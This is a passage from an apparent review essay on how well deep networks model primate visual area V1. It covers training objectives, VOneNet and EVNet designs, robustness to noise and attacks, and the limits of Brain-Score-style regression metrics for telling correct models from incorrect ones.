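where C is the computation spent on training, in units of 10¹³ operations. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the second term by 0.69, so each tenfold increase removes about 31% of the remaining distance to 0.48. The curve for human-like behaviour has no such limit below a perfect score. The gain from extra computation was largest for behaviour, then IT, V4, V2 and finally V1.

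Before training, convolutional networks such as ResNets already had fairly high neural scores but near-zero scores for human-like behaviour. A network that cannot recognise anything can therefore get much of the benchmark's score for early visual areas.

The gain in V1 might even be overstated, because a less trained network may match V1 best in a different layer. Gokce and Schrimpf chose the V1 layer using fully trained networks and kept it for versions trained on fewer photographs. Leutenegger found that the second layer matched V1 best in the untrained network and the first layer did in the trained one.

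ResNets trained without labels, using SimCLR, followed the same pattern, with minimal gains in V1 and V2. SimCLR trains a network to respond similarly to two altered crops of the same photograph and differently to other photographs. The choice of images sometimes mattered more. Training on handwritten digits barely changed the average score across brain areas and behaviour, and training on photographs of places raised it less than training on ImageNet did.

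The limit of 0.48 may be partly due to fitting the neurons with too few images. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the analysis to eight datasets from monkeys and people. Scores again levelled off with more training, and differences between architectures shrank. But using more images to fit the regression raised the scores more than anything else they tried. One of their two macaque datasets that include V1 has 22,248 images, but the other has only 135.

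Gokce and colleagues also trained networks partly on brain recordings. For one vision transformer, this raised the average neural score from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. The changes are small, but they show that a network can become a slightly better model of the brain while getting worse at classifying ImageNet images.

Training matters more in later areas. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* found that a network with random weights fitted the texture sensitivity of macaque V2 neurons worse than a trained one. *Brain hierarchy score* compared 29 networks with human fMRI and found that untrained versions lost much of the correspondence between the order of their layers and the order of the brain's visual areas. The loss was greatest in the higher layers.

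### Gabor filters from image statistics

Olshausen and Field's sparse coding offers a rival explanation for V1's filters that involves no task. It describes each patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ, and minimises

E = Σ [ I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch I, summed over its pixels. The second penalizes activity, with weight λ. For each of many patches from natural scenes, the algorithm finds the activities that minimize the sum of the two terms, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

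The penalty S(a) favours elongated patterns. Suppose a patch contains a line of four bright pixels, each with a value of 1, and S(a) is the size of the activity a. Four patterns that each cover one pixel can describe the line with four activities of 1, for a total penalty of 4. One line-shaped pattern can also describe it. If all patterns have a vector length of 1, this one has a value of ½ at each of the four pixels, so it needs an activity of 2 and the penalty is only 2. Edges and lines are common in natural scenes, so over many patches the algorithm settles on localized, striped patterns that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells.

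Sparse coding is therefore a serious alternative to ImageNet training as an explanation for the Gabor-like filters, the most famous part of the match. It needs natural images, but no labels or later stages. It is less clear whether sparse coding can explain the rest of the match. The original demonstration concerned the shapes of the filters, so it did not explain complex cells, and the sparse-coding model that Kindel and colleagues tested on macaque neurons predicted their responses less well than a data-driven network did. An account based on image statistics may need more than sparseness to explain how neurons respond.

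### What is left for object recognition to explain

The case for object recognition is strongest under a loose definition of the goal, but the argument then gives recognition no special role. SimCLR and the layerwise objective use no labels, but they reward responses that stay the same when the view of a scene shifts, which also helps with recognising objects. One could therefore argue that all these networks learn V1-like filters because such filters are a good first step towards recognition. These filters are also a good first step towards judging depth, motion or texture, and V1 supplies signals for all of these.

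Recognition also does not seem to require a V1-like first stage. Yerxa and colleagues froze AlexNet's first stage at random weights and trained only the later stages on ImageNet labels. This network classified 43.9% of distorted photographs correctly, compared with 43.4% for AlexNet with every stage trained. Its errors were also slightly more like people's, scoring 0.173 compared with 0.165 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement. With the layerwise V1 stage in place of the random one, accuracy rose to 46.1%, so a V1-like first stage does help, but the later stages can largely make up for a random one. If so, training on labels does little to give the first stage any particular tuning, which would also explain why supervised training improves the V1 score only modestly.

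The evidence that object recognition explains tuning is better for later visual areas, where training and scale both matter more. For V1, the results suggest that convolutional networks trained on natural photographs learn similar filters under many objectives. Object recognition is one of them, but objectives without labels match the neurons at least as well, so we can't single out recognition as the reason for V1's tuning.

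The original question was about tuning, but almost all of this evidence concerns predicted responses. A more direct test would take copies of one architecture, some trained with labels, some trained with a label-free objective and some untrained, and compare their units' circular variance, spatial frequency and surround suppression with V1's. Yerxa and colleagues had suitable networks but scored them only on prediction. If training with labels produced clearly more V1-like tuning than training without them, that would strengthen the case that object recognition helps explain V1 tuning.

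## Does building V1 mechanisms into a network improve the match?

Networks with V1 mechanisms built in match V1 better than the same networks without them, both in predicting neurons' responses and in reproducing their tuning. Part of the gain in tuning is expected because some designers copied V1's measured tuning into the network and then tested for it. Some of these networks also resist adversarial attacks much better, but this depends mainly on random noise the designers added, and hardly at all on how closely the filters match V1's.

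### A fixed model of V1 as the first stage

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks that predicted V1 neurons better also kept more of their accuracy under weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85 (0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks). A correlation can't show that a V1-like early stage makes a network robust, so they built VOneNets, which replace a network's first block with a fixed-weight model of V1 called the VOneBlock. They trained the remaining layers on ImageNet as usual.

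The VOneBlock is a version of the classical V1 model without divisive normalization. It has 256 simple-cell and 256 complex-cell channels. For each channel, the software draws a preferred orientation, a spatial frequency, and a receptive field size and shape at random from distributions that physiologists measured in V1. The field of view is 8°, and the frequencies range from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree. Each filter takes input from only one of the image's three colour channels.

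The last step adds noise to imitate real V1 neurons, whose spike counts vary between repetitions of an image with a variance about equal to the mean. If r is a unit's response, its noisy response is

r̃ = r + √r · ε

where ε is a random number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Dapello and colleagues first scaled the responses to match the spike counts of monkey neurons in a window of 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324 for an image and 0.073 at rest. For a unit with a response of 0.324, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so it is larger than the response itself. The noise stays on during training and testing. A trained layer then mixes the 512 channels down to the number that the rest of the network expects, which is 64 for ResNet50.

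The VOneBlock scored 0.375 on V1 predictivity, higher than any of the networks with standard ImageNet training and about the same as the adversarially trained ones. When Dapello and colleagues gave it the filter parameters of the 2019 Gabor filter bank, the score fell to 0.296. Neither version has normalization, so the difference comes from the filter parameters.

### Adding circuits and letting training tune them

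Pogoncheff and colleagues took only the form of V1's circuits from physiology and let ImageNet training set many of the details. They tested five components by changing the first stage of ResNet50, and they used that stage's output as the V1 layer in every test.

Centre-surround antagonism begins in the retina, where light in the middle of a cell's receptive field has the opposite effect to light around it. The standard description is a difference of two bell-shaped curves:

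D(x, y) = (α/2πσ_c²) exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ_c²) − (α/2πσ_s²) exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ_s²)

The centre's width σ_c is smaller than the surround's width σ_s, and the sign of α determines whether the centre excites or inhibits. Training adjusts the widths. Pogoncheff and colleagues applied these filters to a quarter of the 3 × 3 convolutions in the first stage.

Local receptive fields remove the weight copying that makes convolution biologically implausible. An ordinary convolution and its local version differ by one subscript:

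convolution: y(i, j) = Σ w(u, v) x(i + u, j + v)

local: y(i, j) = Σ wᵢⱼ(u, v) x(i + u, j + v)

In the local version, each position (i, j) has its own weights, but only in the last 3 × 3 convolution before the V1 readout.

Tuned normalization divides each unit's activity by that of units at the same position in other feature maps:

x′_c = x_c / (1 + Σₖ p_cₖ xₖ)

Here x_c is the activity in feature map c. The weights p_cₖ follow a bell-shaped curve centred halfway round the list of maps, so in a layer with 64 maps, map 37 suppresses map 5 the most. Training sets the width of the curve. The order of the maps is arbitrary before training, so training also has to determine which features suppress which. This step pools over a single position, unlike the normalization that produces surround suppression in the classical model. The fourth component was a more conventional divisive normalization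 that pools over both space and feature maps with learned weights.

Cortical magnification refers to the large share of V1's surface that serves the centre of gaze. To imitate it, the software divides a feature map into rings and wedges around its centre, with wider rings further out. It pools the values in each cell of this grid and writes the result to a new rectangular map:

cell (i, j) = all points with rᵢ ≤ r < rᵢ₊₁ and θⱼ ≤ θ < θⱼ₊₁

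where r is distance from the centre and θ is the angle around it. A 3 × 3 filter on the new map covers a small area near the centre of gaze and a larger one further out. The filter also rotates as it moves around a ring. If it prefers horizontal stripes to the right of the centre, it prefers vertical stripes above it. A single feature map therefore gains units with many preferred orientations and sizes, which ordinary convolution rules out.

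Each component on its own gave these results, averaged over three training runs:

| Component added | ImageNet accuracy | V1 predictivity | Property score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 0.295 | 0.805 |
| Centre-surround antagonism | 61.0% | 0.304 | 0.786 |
| Local receptive fields | 60.9% | 0.300 | 0.799 |
| Divisive normalization | 60.6% | 0.271 | 0.815 |
| Tuned normalization | 60.8% | 0.274 | 0.820 |
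| Cortical magnification | 54.8% | 0.370 | 0.805 |

Cortical magnification was the only mechanism that made a large difference, and it did so only for predictivity. It left the property score unchanged because a better match in response magnitude (0.790 to 0.917) offset a worse one in surround modulation (0.820 to 0.664). The other changes in property score are about as large as the variation between training runs. Centre-surround filters lowered the surround modulation score from 0.820 to 0.773, which surprised Pogoncheff and colleagues.

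They then combined the components, leaving out conventional divisive normalization because it can't operate alongside the tuned version, and removed them one at a time:

| Components | ImageNet accuracy | V1 predictivity | Property score | Surround modulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 55.1% | 0.357 | 0.852 | 0.779 |
| All but centre-surround | 54.3% | 0.353 | 0.857 | 0.808 |
| All but local receptive fields | 54.1% | 0.340 | 0.858 | 0.775 |
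| All but tuned normalization | 55.2% | 0.364 | 0.820 | 0.719 |
| All but cortical magnification | 60.3% | 0.276 | 0.834 | 0.890 |
| Tuned normalization and magnification | 54.1% | 0.351 | 0.845 | 0.794 |
| Local fields and magnification | 55.5% | 0.384 | 0.803 | 0.625 |
| Local fields and tuned normalization | 60.6% | 0.287 | 0.835 | 0.898 |

Cortical magnification and tuned normalization account for most of the improvement, but they improve different scores. Without cortical magnification, predictivity falls below that of the unmodified network. Without tuned normalization, the property score loses most of its gain. The network with the highest predictivity, 0.384, has a property score no better than the unmodified network's, so the best choice of components depends on which score is used.

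Pogoncheff and colleagues concluded from the average of the two scores that every component except centre-surround antagonism contributes to the match. The evidence for local receptive fields is weak, because removing them lowered this average by only 0.006. They report no spread between training runs for the combinations, but for cortical magnification alone the spread in this average was 0.014.

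The full combination of V1 mechanisms lowers ImageNet accuracy by about six percentage points, almost entirely because of cortical magnification. Many ImageNet photographs have the object off to one side, where cortical magnification makes the network sample the image coarsely. Averaging the network's predictions over five crops of each photograph raised accuracy from 55.1% to 59.9% without changing the V1 scores.

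Cortical magnification improves predictivity even without training. In a ResNet50 with random weights, it raised the score from 0.223 to 0.276, but adding all four components together gave only 0.225. Property scores depend much less on training. The untrained network scored 0.710, and conventional divisive normalization raised that to 0.792, nearly as high as the trained network without that normalization.

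Adversarial training improved predictivity further. The adversarially trained network with all four components reached 0.430, compared with 0.352 for an adversarially trained ResNet50 without them and 0.409 for the previous leaderboard record. Its property score was 0.829, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 44.8%.

### Modelling the retina and thalamus as well

The VOneBlock receives raw pixels, without the processing that the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus do before signals reach V1. Piper and colleagues added a model of this processing in front of the VOneBlock and called the result an EVNet. An earlier version, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), used smaller images and no noise.

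The new stage has two parallel pathways, named after the two main types of cell in the lateral geniculate nucleus. The P pathway has three colour-sensitive channels, and the M pathway has one channel that ignores colour. Each pathway starts with light adaptation:

x_LA = (x − x̄) / x̄

where x is a pixel's value and x̄ the average over the image. A pixel of 120 in an image with an average of 100 becomes 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 if the light doubles and the values become 240 and 200. A centre-surround filter follows, then contrast normalization:

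x_CN = x_DoG / (c₅₀ + √(x_DoG² ∗ w))ⁿ

Here x_DoG is the filter's output and "∗ w" means a weighted average over the neighbourhood. The constants c₅₀ and n set how strongly local contrast reduces the response. A large grating raises the local average and so suppresses the cell.

Piper and colleagues chose the parameters with an automatic search to bring six properties of the model cells close to average values measured in the lateral geniculate nucleus. The search matched the radii of the centre and surround well, but matched some other properties poorly. For example, the radius of the excitatory region in P cells was 0.094° in the model and 0.236° in the recordings.

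They compared the EVNet with ResNet50 and with a slightly updated VOneNet, all trained on full-size ImageNet images:

| | ResNet50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 predictivity | 0.271 | 0.375 | 0.364 |
| Property score | 0.637 | 0.754 | 0.826 |
| Spatial frequency tuning | 0.754 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Receptive field size | 0.214 | 0.482 | 0.726 |
| Surround modulation | 0.389 | 0.373 | 0.614 |
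| ImageNet accuracy | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |

The V1 filters improved predictivity, and the earlier stages improved receptive field size and surround modulation. When Piper and colleagues removed contrast normalization, surround modulation fell back to 0.370, so the normalization produces that improvement. Removing the M pathway had almost the same effect. Removing the P pathway raised the property score to 0.845, the highest of any variant, but cut ImageNet accuracy to 60.7%.

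None of these networks reaches the 0.90 of the better classical model from 2021, which has divisive normalization within V1 itself. Piper and colleagues also suspect that their V1 stage needs its own normalization, because surround modulation remains low.

### How much of the score did the designers put in?

The VOneBlock draws its preferred spatial frequencies from measurements of V1 neurons, and the benchmark also uses V1 measurements to score them. A high score on that property therefore mostly confirms that the software sampled correctly and that the field of view is right. Piper and colleagues also narrowed the field of view to 7° and extended the filters to 8 cycles per degree to match V1's distributions better.

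Their scores for individual properties show how far this circularity goes:

| Property | How the VOneBlock's design affects it | ResNet50 | VOneNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientation | Sampled from V1 data | 0.943 | 0.985 |
| Preferred spatial frequency | Sampled from V1 data | 0.551 | 0.961 |
| Spatial frequency bandwidth | Follows from the sampled filter shapes | 0.826 | 0.962 |
| Orientation half-bandwidth | Follows from the sampled filter shapes | 0.659 | 0.922 |
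| Circular variance | Follows from the sampled filter shapes | 0.818 | 0.742 |
| F1/F0 ratio | Depends on the equal split of simple and complex cells | 0.349 | 0.737 |
| Grating summation field | Depends partly on the sampled filter sizes | 0.272 | 0.547 |
| Surround suppression index | No mechanism included | 0.389 | 0.373 |

Copying V1's filter shapes did not guarantee a match even for orientation tuning. The VOneNet matched V1 better than ResNet50 on half-bandwidth but worse on circular variance. The likely reason is that many V1 neurons keep firing at every orientation, as Ringach and colleagues found. A Gabor filter with a realistic peak does not, so it is too selective overall. ResNet50 has a more realistic spread of circular variance, even though it received no V1 data.

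The score of a model with built-in V1 mechanisms can test whether measurements from different experiments fit together. For example, filter shapes measured in one set of neurons produce the right bandwidths for gratings, as they should if the measurements are consistent. If a model has V1's filters but the wrong surround suppression, the filters alone are not enough to produce that suppression. Predictivity is a fairer test than the property score because the designers sampled the filters from general distributions, without using the responses of the 102 benchmark neurons.

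The EVNet's improvement over the VOneNet is less circular than the VOneNet's improvement over ResNet50. About a quarter of the VOneNet's advantage in property score comes from spatial frequency tuning, the group of properties that its designers set most directly. Almost all of the EVNet's further gain comes from receptive field size and surround modulation, and the parameters that produced this gain came from the lateral geniculate nucleus. This is some evidence that V1 inherits part of its surround suppression from that nucleus, although a score of 0.614 is far from a close match.

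Pogoncheff and colleagues did not copy measurements of V1 into their networks, but they did use the V1 benchmark score to pick the V1 layer and to decide which component to remove next. Because there were only eight combinations, this selection probably inflated the results only slightly.

Scores should also be interpreted differently when tuning is built in rather than learned. ResNet50's architecture and training on photographs produced its score of 0.551 on preferred spatial frequency, so even this mediocre match is evidence about where such tuning could come from. The VOneNet's 0.961 provides no such evidence, because its designers chose the filters and training never changes them. A VOneNet can, however, test whether V1's tuning is useful to later layers.

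### V1-like filters or noise?

Dapello and colleagues tested usefulness by measuring robustness to attacks and to common image corruptions. In the attacks, someone who knows the network's weights changes an image's pixels to cause an error. The weakest attack of one type could change each pixel by at most a quarter of one brightness level on the usual 255-step scale. The 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and random noise, were each applied at five strengths.

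The table gives the percentage of images that each ResNet50-based network classified correctly. The figures for the altered VOneNets are the full model's accuracy adjusted by the reported changes.

| Network | Attacked | Corrupted | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| VOneNet | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |
| VOneNet without noise | 20.5 | 41.5 | 74.3 |
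| VOneNet with evenly distributed filter parameters | 51.5 | 38.9 | 71.2 |
| VOneNet without high frequencies | 47.3 | 41.9 | 67.0 |
| VOneNet without low frequencies | 49.5 | 39.3 | 71.8 |
| VOneNet without complex cells | 46.6 | 40.6 | 72.5 |
| VOneNet without simple cells | 49.1 | 35.2 | 69.6 |

The VOneNet scores 34.7 percentage points higher than ResNet50 on attacked images, but removing its noise eliminates 30.6 of those points. The noise works better in combination with the VOneNet's filters, though. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, the average gain across attacks and corruptions was less than half of the VOneNet's.

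Noise could help just by hiding from the attacker which way to change the pixels. To counter this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten noisy samples at each step of an attack. When they switched the noise off during attacks on a network trained with it, more than half of the gain in robustness remained. Training with noise therefore seems to make the later layers depend on features that small changes don't disturb.

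VOneNet's filters slightly improve accuracy on corrupted images, while its noise slightly reduces it. Without noise, VOneNet classified 41.5% of these images correctly, 2.7 points more than ResNet50. Simple cells matter most for corrupted images, whereas complex cells matter more for resisting adversarial attacks.

Matching V1's distributions of filter parameters made little difference to robustness. One version drew its parameters evenly from the biological range, so it still had Gabor filters but not V1's mixture of them. Its accuracy on attacked images was unchanged within error, and its accuracy on corrupted images fell by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion from tests of VOneNets on corrupted 64-pixel images. Both results could be right if V1's mixture of filters helps with corruptions but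 not with attacks, though the benefit on full-size ImageNet photographs is small.

The VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 about equally well, but the one with noise is far more robust. This weakens the most natural reading of the 0.85 correlation, which is that V1-like filters make a network robust. A network can predict V1 about as well as adversarially trained networks do and still classify only 20.5% of attacked images correctly. Kong and colleagues found that training for robustness improves the match to V1, so robustness may lead to V1-like filters more reliably than the reverse.

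Results from the later designs support this. When Piper and colleagues removed the whole VOneBlock from the EVNet, accuracy on attacked images fell only from 53.8% to 51.8%, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 41.9% to 42.7%. Contrast normalization made the surround suppression more V1-like, but removing it barely affected robustness. Removing the noise from the retina and thalamus stage lowered accuracy on attacked images to 48.5%, even though the researchers increased the noise in the V1 stage to compensate.

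Pogoncheff and colleagues added no noise, and their two networks with the best average V1 scores were about 23% accurate on corrupted images, compared with 27.8% for the unmodified ResNet50. This was partly because they were also less accurate on clean images. All three networks lost about 46 percentage points between clean and corrupted images, so the closer match to V1 did not make the networks more robust to corruption.

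## Can the scores tell a correct model of V1 from an incorrect one?

The V1 scores can be used to rule out many poor models, but not to reliably distinguish the correct model from other good ones. For example, the VOneBlock predicts V1 neurons better than any network with standard ImageNet training, yet it lacks divisive normalization, a mechanism that V1 uses. Its surround suppression also matches V1's slightly less well than an ordinary ResNet50's does.

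Nobody knows the correct model of V1 in full, but researchers can check the scores against artificial networks, because they know exactly how those work.

### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain recordings with the responses of a known network and then scored candidate models against those responses in the usual way. If the method works, the candidate with the same architecture as the known network should score highest.

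They used six architectures. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, CORnet-S is recurrent, and ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer. The sixth, MLP-Mixer, alternates between combining information across patches of the image and across features. Each network in turn played the brain, and all six were candidates. The candidate with the correct architecture usually had different weights from the stand-in, because its training had started from different random values. (For MLP-Mixer, the two had identical weights.)

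The networks processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects. Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the stand-in brain, used ridge regression to predict each unit from each candidate layer, and took the median correlation. Identifying the correct model is much easier here than with a real brain, because the stand-in's responses contain no noise, the correct architecture is always among the candidates, and 3,000 units is about 30 times the number of V1 neurons in the Brain-Score benchmark.

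The correct architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but an incorrect one did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When ResNet18 stood in for the brain, CORnet-S had higher regression scores than ResNet18 itself for some layers. A researcher who trusted those scores would have concluded that the "brain" had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. For other layers, the correct architecture scored highest, but its lead over at least one rival was not statistically significant.

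Centered kernel alignment did better, giving the correct architecture the highest score for every stand-in, although some wrong candidates came close. When Han and colleagues used all the units in each layer instead of 3,000, the correct architecture scored much higher than the others. Recording from more neurons should therefore help, but V1 has an estimated 35 million, and physiologists typically record from a few hundred at most.

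In a second test, Han and colleagues excluded each stand-in's exact architecture from the candidates and checked only whether the scores revealed its general type. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three stand-ins (VGG13, ResNet34 and the transformer ViT-L/16). With regression, the scores of the two types did not differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of ViT-L/16. With centered kernel alignment, they did not differ significantly for one, seven and seven layers. Scores also varied so much among candidates of the same type that someone who tested only a few of each could easily have picked the wrong type.

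### The images matter

To compare sets of images, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (score of correct model − mean score of wrong models) / (score of correct model + mean score of wrong models)

If the correct model scores 0.9 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. An index of 0 means the correct model does no better than the average wrong one.

Of the four image sets tested, the textures and noise from Brain-Score's public V1 benchmark gave the lowest index for every stand-in, including the early layers that researchers usually compare with V1. The other three sets were photographs from ImageNet, photographs from the wider web, and synthetic objects. The index also rose with depth, so early layers were the hardest to tell apart.

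The small number of textures and noise images may explain part of this result. There were only 135, compared with at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets, and a regression fitted to fewer images is less accurate. Brain-Score's private benchmark has 315 images, so it probably shares some of this weakness. The 2019 recordings by Cadena and colleagues, with 7,250 images based on photographs, should be better for telling models apart.

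### V1 as a partial exception

Han and colleagues also scored 15 trained networks on real recordings from macaques. The networks were nearly tied in the later areas, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT, even though some were convolutional and others were transformers. In V1, three VOneNets scored significantly higher than the rest.

So the V1 benchmark can detect some differences between models. But the three VOneNets share a first stage, the VOneBlock, and differ only in the network behind it, so the benchmark detected one particular set of filters, and we can infer little from it about the rest of the architecture. This is consistent with Dapello and colleagues' own tests, in which the V1 score depended on the VOneBlock's filter parameters but hardly at all on its noise.

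The regression scores may also be close to the highest this method can give. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet predicted the brain recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet with different starting weights, or slightly better. Yet AlexNet must be more like another AlexNet than like a monkey's brain. The two comparisons used different images and units, and Brain-Score's noise correction may have raised the brain scores. Even so, if a model with the right architecture would fall about as far short of a perfect score, the size of that gap is a poor guide to how wrong a model's architecture is.

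### Why different networks get the same regression score

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* gives a formula for the error when ridge regression predicts neurons' responses from network units. The error depends on how a layer's variance is spread over patterns of response and how much of the neurons' variance follows the same patterns.

Suppose a network processes P images. Principal components analysis describes a layer's responses with P patterns, each of which assigns one number to every image. Let λᵢ be the strength of pattern i in the layer, and let Wᵢ be the share of the neurons' total variance that follows this pattern. After a fit to p of the images, the expected error is

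E = Σ WᵢEᵢ, where Eᵢ = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting a response of zero to every image. The numbers κ and γ are the same for all patterns:

κ = α + κ Σ λᵢ / (pλᵢ + κ)

γ = Σ pλᵢ² / (pλᵢ + κ)²

Here α is the ridge penalty, which the researchers set close to zero.

The formula is easier to follow with one substitution. Let aᵢ = pλᵢ / (pλᵢ + κ), which is roughly the fraction of pattern i that the regression learns. If the penalty is negligible, these fractions add up to p, so a fit to 81 images can learn the equivalent of 81 patterns. Strong patterns take most of this budget. The error for each pattern becomes

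Eᵢ = (1 − aᵢ)² / (1 − Σ aⱼ² / p)

The numerator is small for patterns that the regression has mostly learned. Dividing by the denominator increases every error, because a regression with almost no penalty also fits chance features of the training images.

The theory assumes many images, but a small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are ten patterns and six training images. In one layer, five patterns are 21 times as strong as the other five. The regression learns 0.9 of each strong pattern and 0.3 of each weak one, and these fractions add up to six, the number of training images. The error is 0.04 for each strong pattern and 1.96 for each weak one. In a second layer, all ten patterns are equally strong, so the regression learns 0.6 of each, and the error for each is 0.40.

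| | Error if 90% of neural variance follows the first five patterns | Error if 50% does |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with five strong and five weak patterns | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Layer with ten equal patterns | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first layer is the better model in one column and the worse one in the other. One common measure of a layer's dimensionality, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², is 5.5 for the first layer and 10 for the second. Whether a higher or lower value is better depends on which patterns the neurons follow. In the real recordings, too, this measure did not correlate well with prediction error.

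Layers with the same total error can also fail in different ways. If W̃ᵢ = WᵢEᵢ is the part of the error that comes from pattern i, the theory describes the errors with a radius R and a dimension D:

R = √(Σ W̃ᵢ²), D = (Σ W̃ᵢ)² / Σ W̃ᵢ², E = R√D

An error of 0.2 could come entirely from one pattern, which gives R = 0.2 and D = 1, or from 100 patterns that contribute 0.002 each, which gives R = 0.02 and D = 100. A benchmark that reports only E gives the same score to a layer that misses one thing about the neurons and a layer that is slightly wrong about many things.

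### What the formula shows in V1

The researchers tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 networks, using the 135 public textures and noise images for V1 and 3,200 images for V4 and IT. They fitted each regression on 60% of the images. The predicted errors agreed closely with the measured ones, with an R² of 0.90 in V1 and 0.97 in V4 and IT. The models ranked in much the same order under this regression as under Brain-Score's partial least squares.

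Because the formula separates strengths from alignment, the researchers could combine the λs of one layer with the Ws of another and calculate the hybrid's error. In V1, using the λs of an early layer lowered the error, but using the Ws of an early layer instead of a late one made little difference. An early layer's better V1 score therefore came mainly from how its variance was spread over patterns, not from closer alignment between those patterns and the neurons' responses. This weakens the usual inference that an early layer scores better because it computes what V1 computes.

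Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered the V1 error in the early layers of ResNet50 by improving the alignment, and the change in the λs hardly mattered. The improvement was spread fairly evenly over the patterns. These results are better evidence of a real gain in similarity, and they agree with Kong and colleagues' finding that the decay of variance across patterns was only weakly related to robustness.

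The formula also implies that a ranking can depend on the number of images. A fit to few images captures almost nothing about weak patterns, so two layers that differ only in those patterns will have similar scores until the experimenter shows more images. This is a particular concern in V1, where the fits used only 81 images. The theory also ignores the noise in real neurons' responses. Finally, the networks showed far fewer combinations of radius and dimension at each level of error than the researchers had expected.

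### Comparing a model with another animal

One proposed repair is to replace the noise ceiling with a comparison between animals. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (February 2025) turns this into a formal test. The experimenter chooses a distance M and collects two sets of values:

Δ_animals = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals}

Δ_model = {M(X_model, Xᵢ) for every animal}

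Xᵢ is the set of responses recorded from animal i. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the model's distances and those between animals, and if the model's distances are not systematically larger. A complete model of the brain also has to match behaviour, but researchers can test a model of a single area on its own.

The position paper applies the test to IT recordings from macaques and finds that a simple feedforward network's similarity to the animals is already close to the similarity between animals. For common IT and human fMRI benchmarks, it estimates that the best models reach about 90% of that level. It concludes that vision scientists need new benchmarks more than small improvements on these.

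The test is weak for V1 in practice because many recordings come from only two monkeys. Two monkeys give two comparisons between animals, one in each direction, and two comparisons with the model. With two values in each set, a one-sided rank test can't produce a p-value below 1/6, so it can't reject any model at the usual 5% level. The result then depends on the second condition, which amounts to comparing two pairs of numbers. The position paper acknowledges that limited data can make the test too lenient, and recommends measuring how the similarity between animals changes with the number of neurons and images.

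Human fMRI studies include more individuals. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With regression, the best networks matched or exceeded the similarity between people in almost every visual area. With representational similarity analysis, the best score in V1 was 57% of the similarity between people, from a version of the video network V-JEPA 2. An ImageNet-trained ResNet50 reached 33%. A model of human V1 can therefore seem nearly complete or far from complete, depending on the measure.

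The same V1 results show that a score can separate networks with the same architecture. Höfling and colleagues included 26 versions of ResNet50 trained for different tasks on the same 4 million indoor scenes. In V1, the version trained to find texture edges reached 34% of the similarity between people, and the one trained to classify objects reached 16%.

### Choosing the regression by how well it links animals

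Even with a pass mark based on animals, the experimenter must still choose how to map the model onto the brain. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) proposed basing this choice on comparisons between animals too. They look for the strictest set of mappings that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then use the same set between model and brain. A good set should make the same brain area look similar in different animals while keeping different areas distinguishable.

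They measured this with a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the mean dissimilarity between one animal's area and the same area in other animals, and b is its mean dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A very flexible mapping reduces b, because it can predict almost anything. A very strict mapping raises a, because it can't allow for ordinary differences between individuals.

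Thobani and colleagues first studied copies of a modified AlexNet trained from different random starting weights. Each unit passes its input x through the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth form of rectification. In the middle layers, the units' inputs in one copy were almost linearly related to those in another, but because softplus is nonlinear, linear regression predicted one copy's outputs from another's only moderately well.

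Suppose a unit in one copy has inputs of −2, −1 and 2 for three images, and a unit in the other copy has inputs of 2, 1 and −2. After the softplus, the outputs are 0.13, 0.31 and 2.13 in the first copy and 2.13, 1.31 and 0.13 in the second. The three pairs of outputs do not lie on a straight line, so a linear fit from one unit to the other cannot be perfect. Thobani and colleagues' "zippering" transform undoes the softplus, fits a linear mapping between the inputs, and applies the softplus again. In this example, it recovers the second unit exactly. On the simulated population, it predicted responses and separated the layers better than linear regression did.

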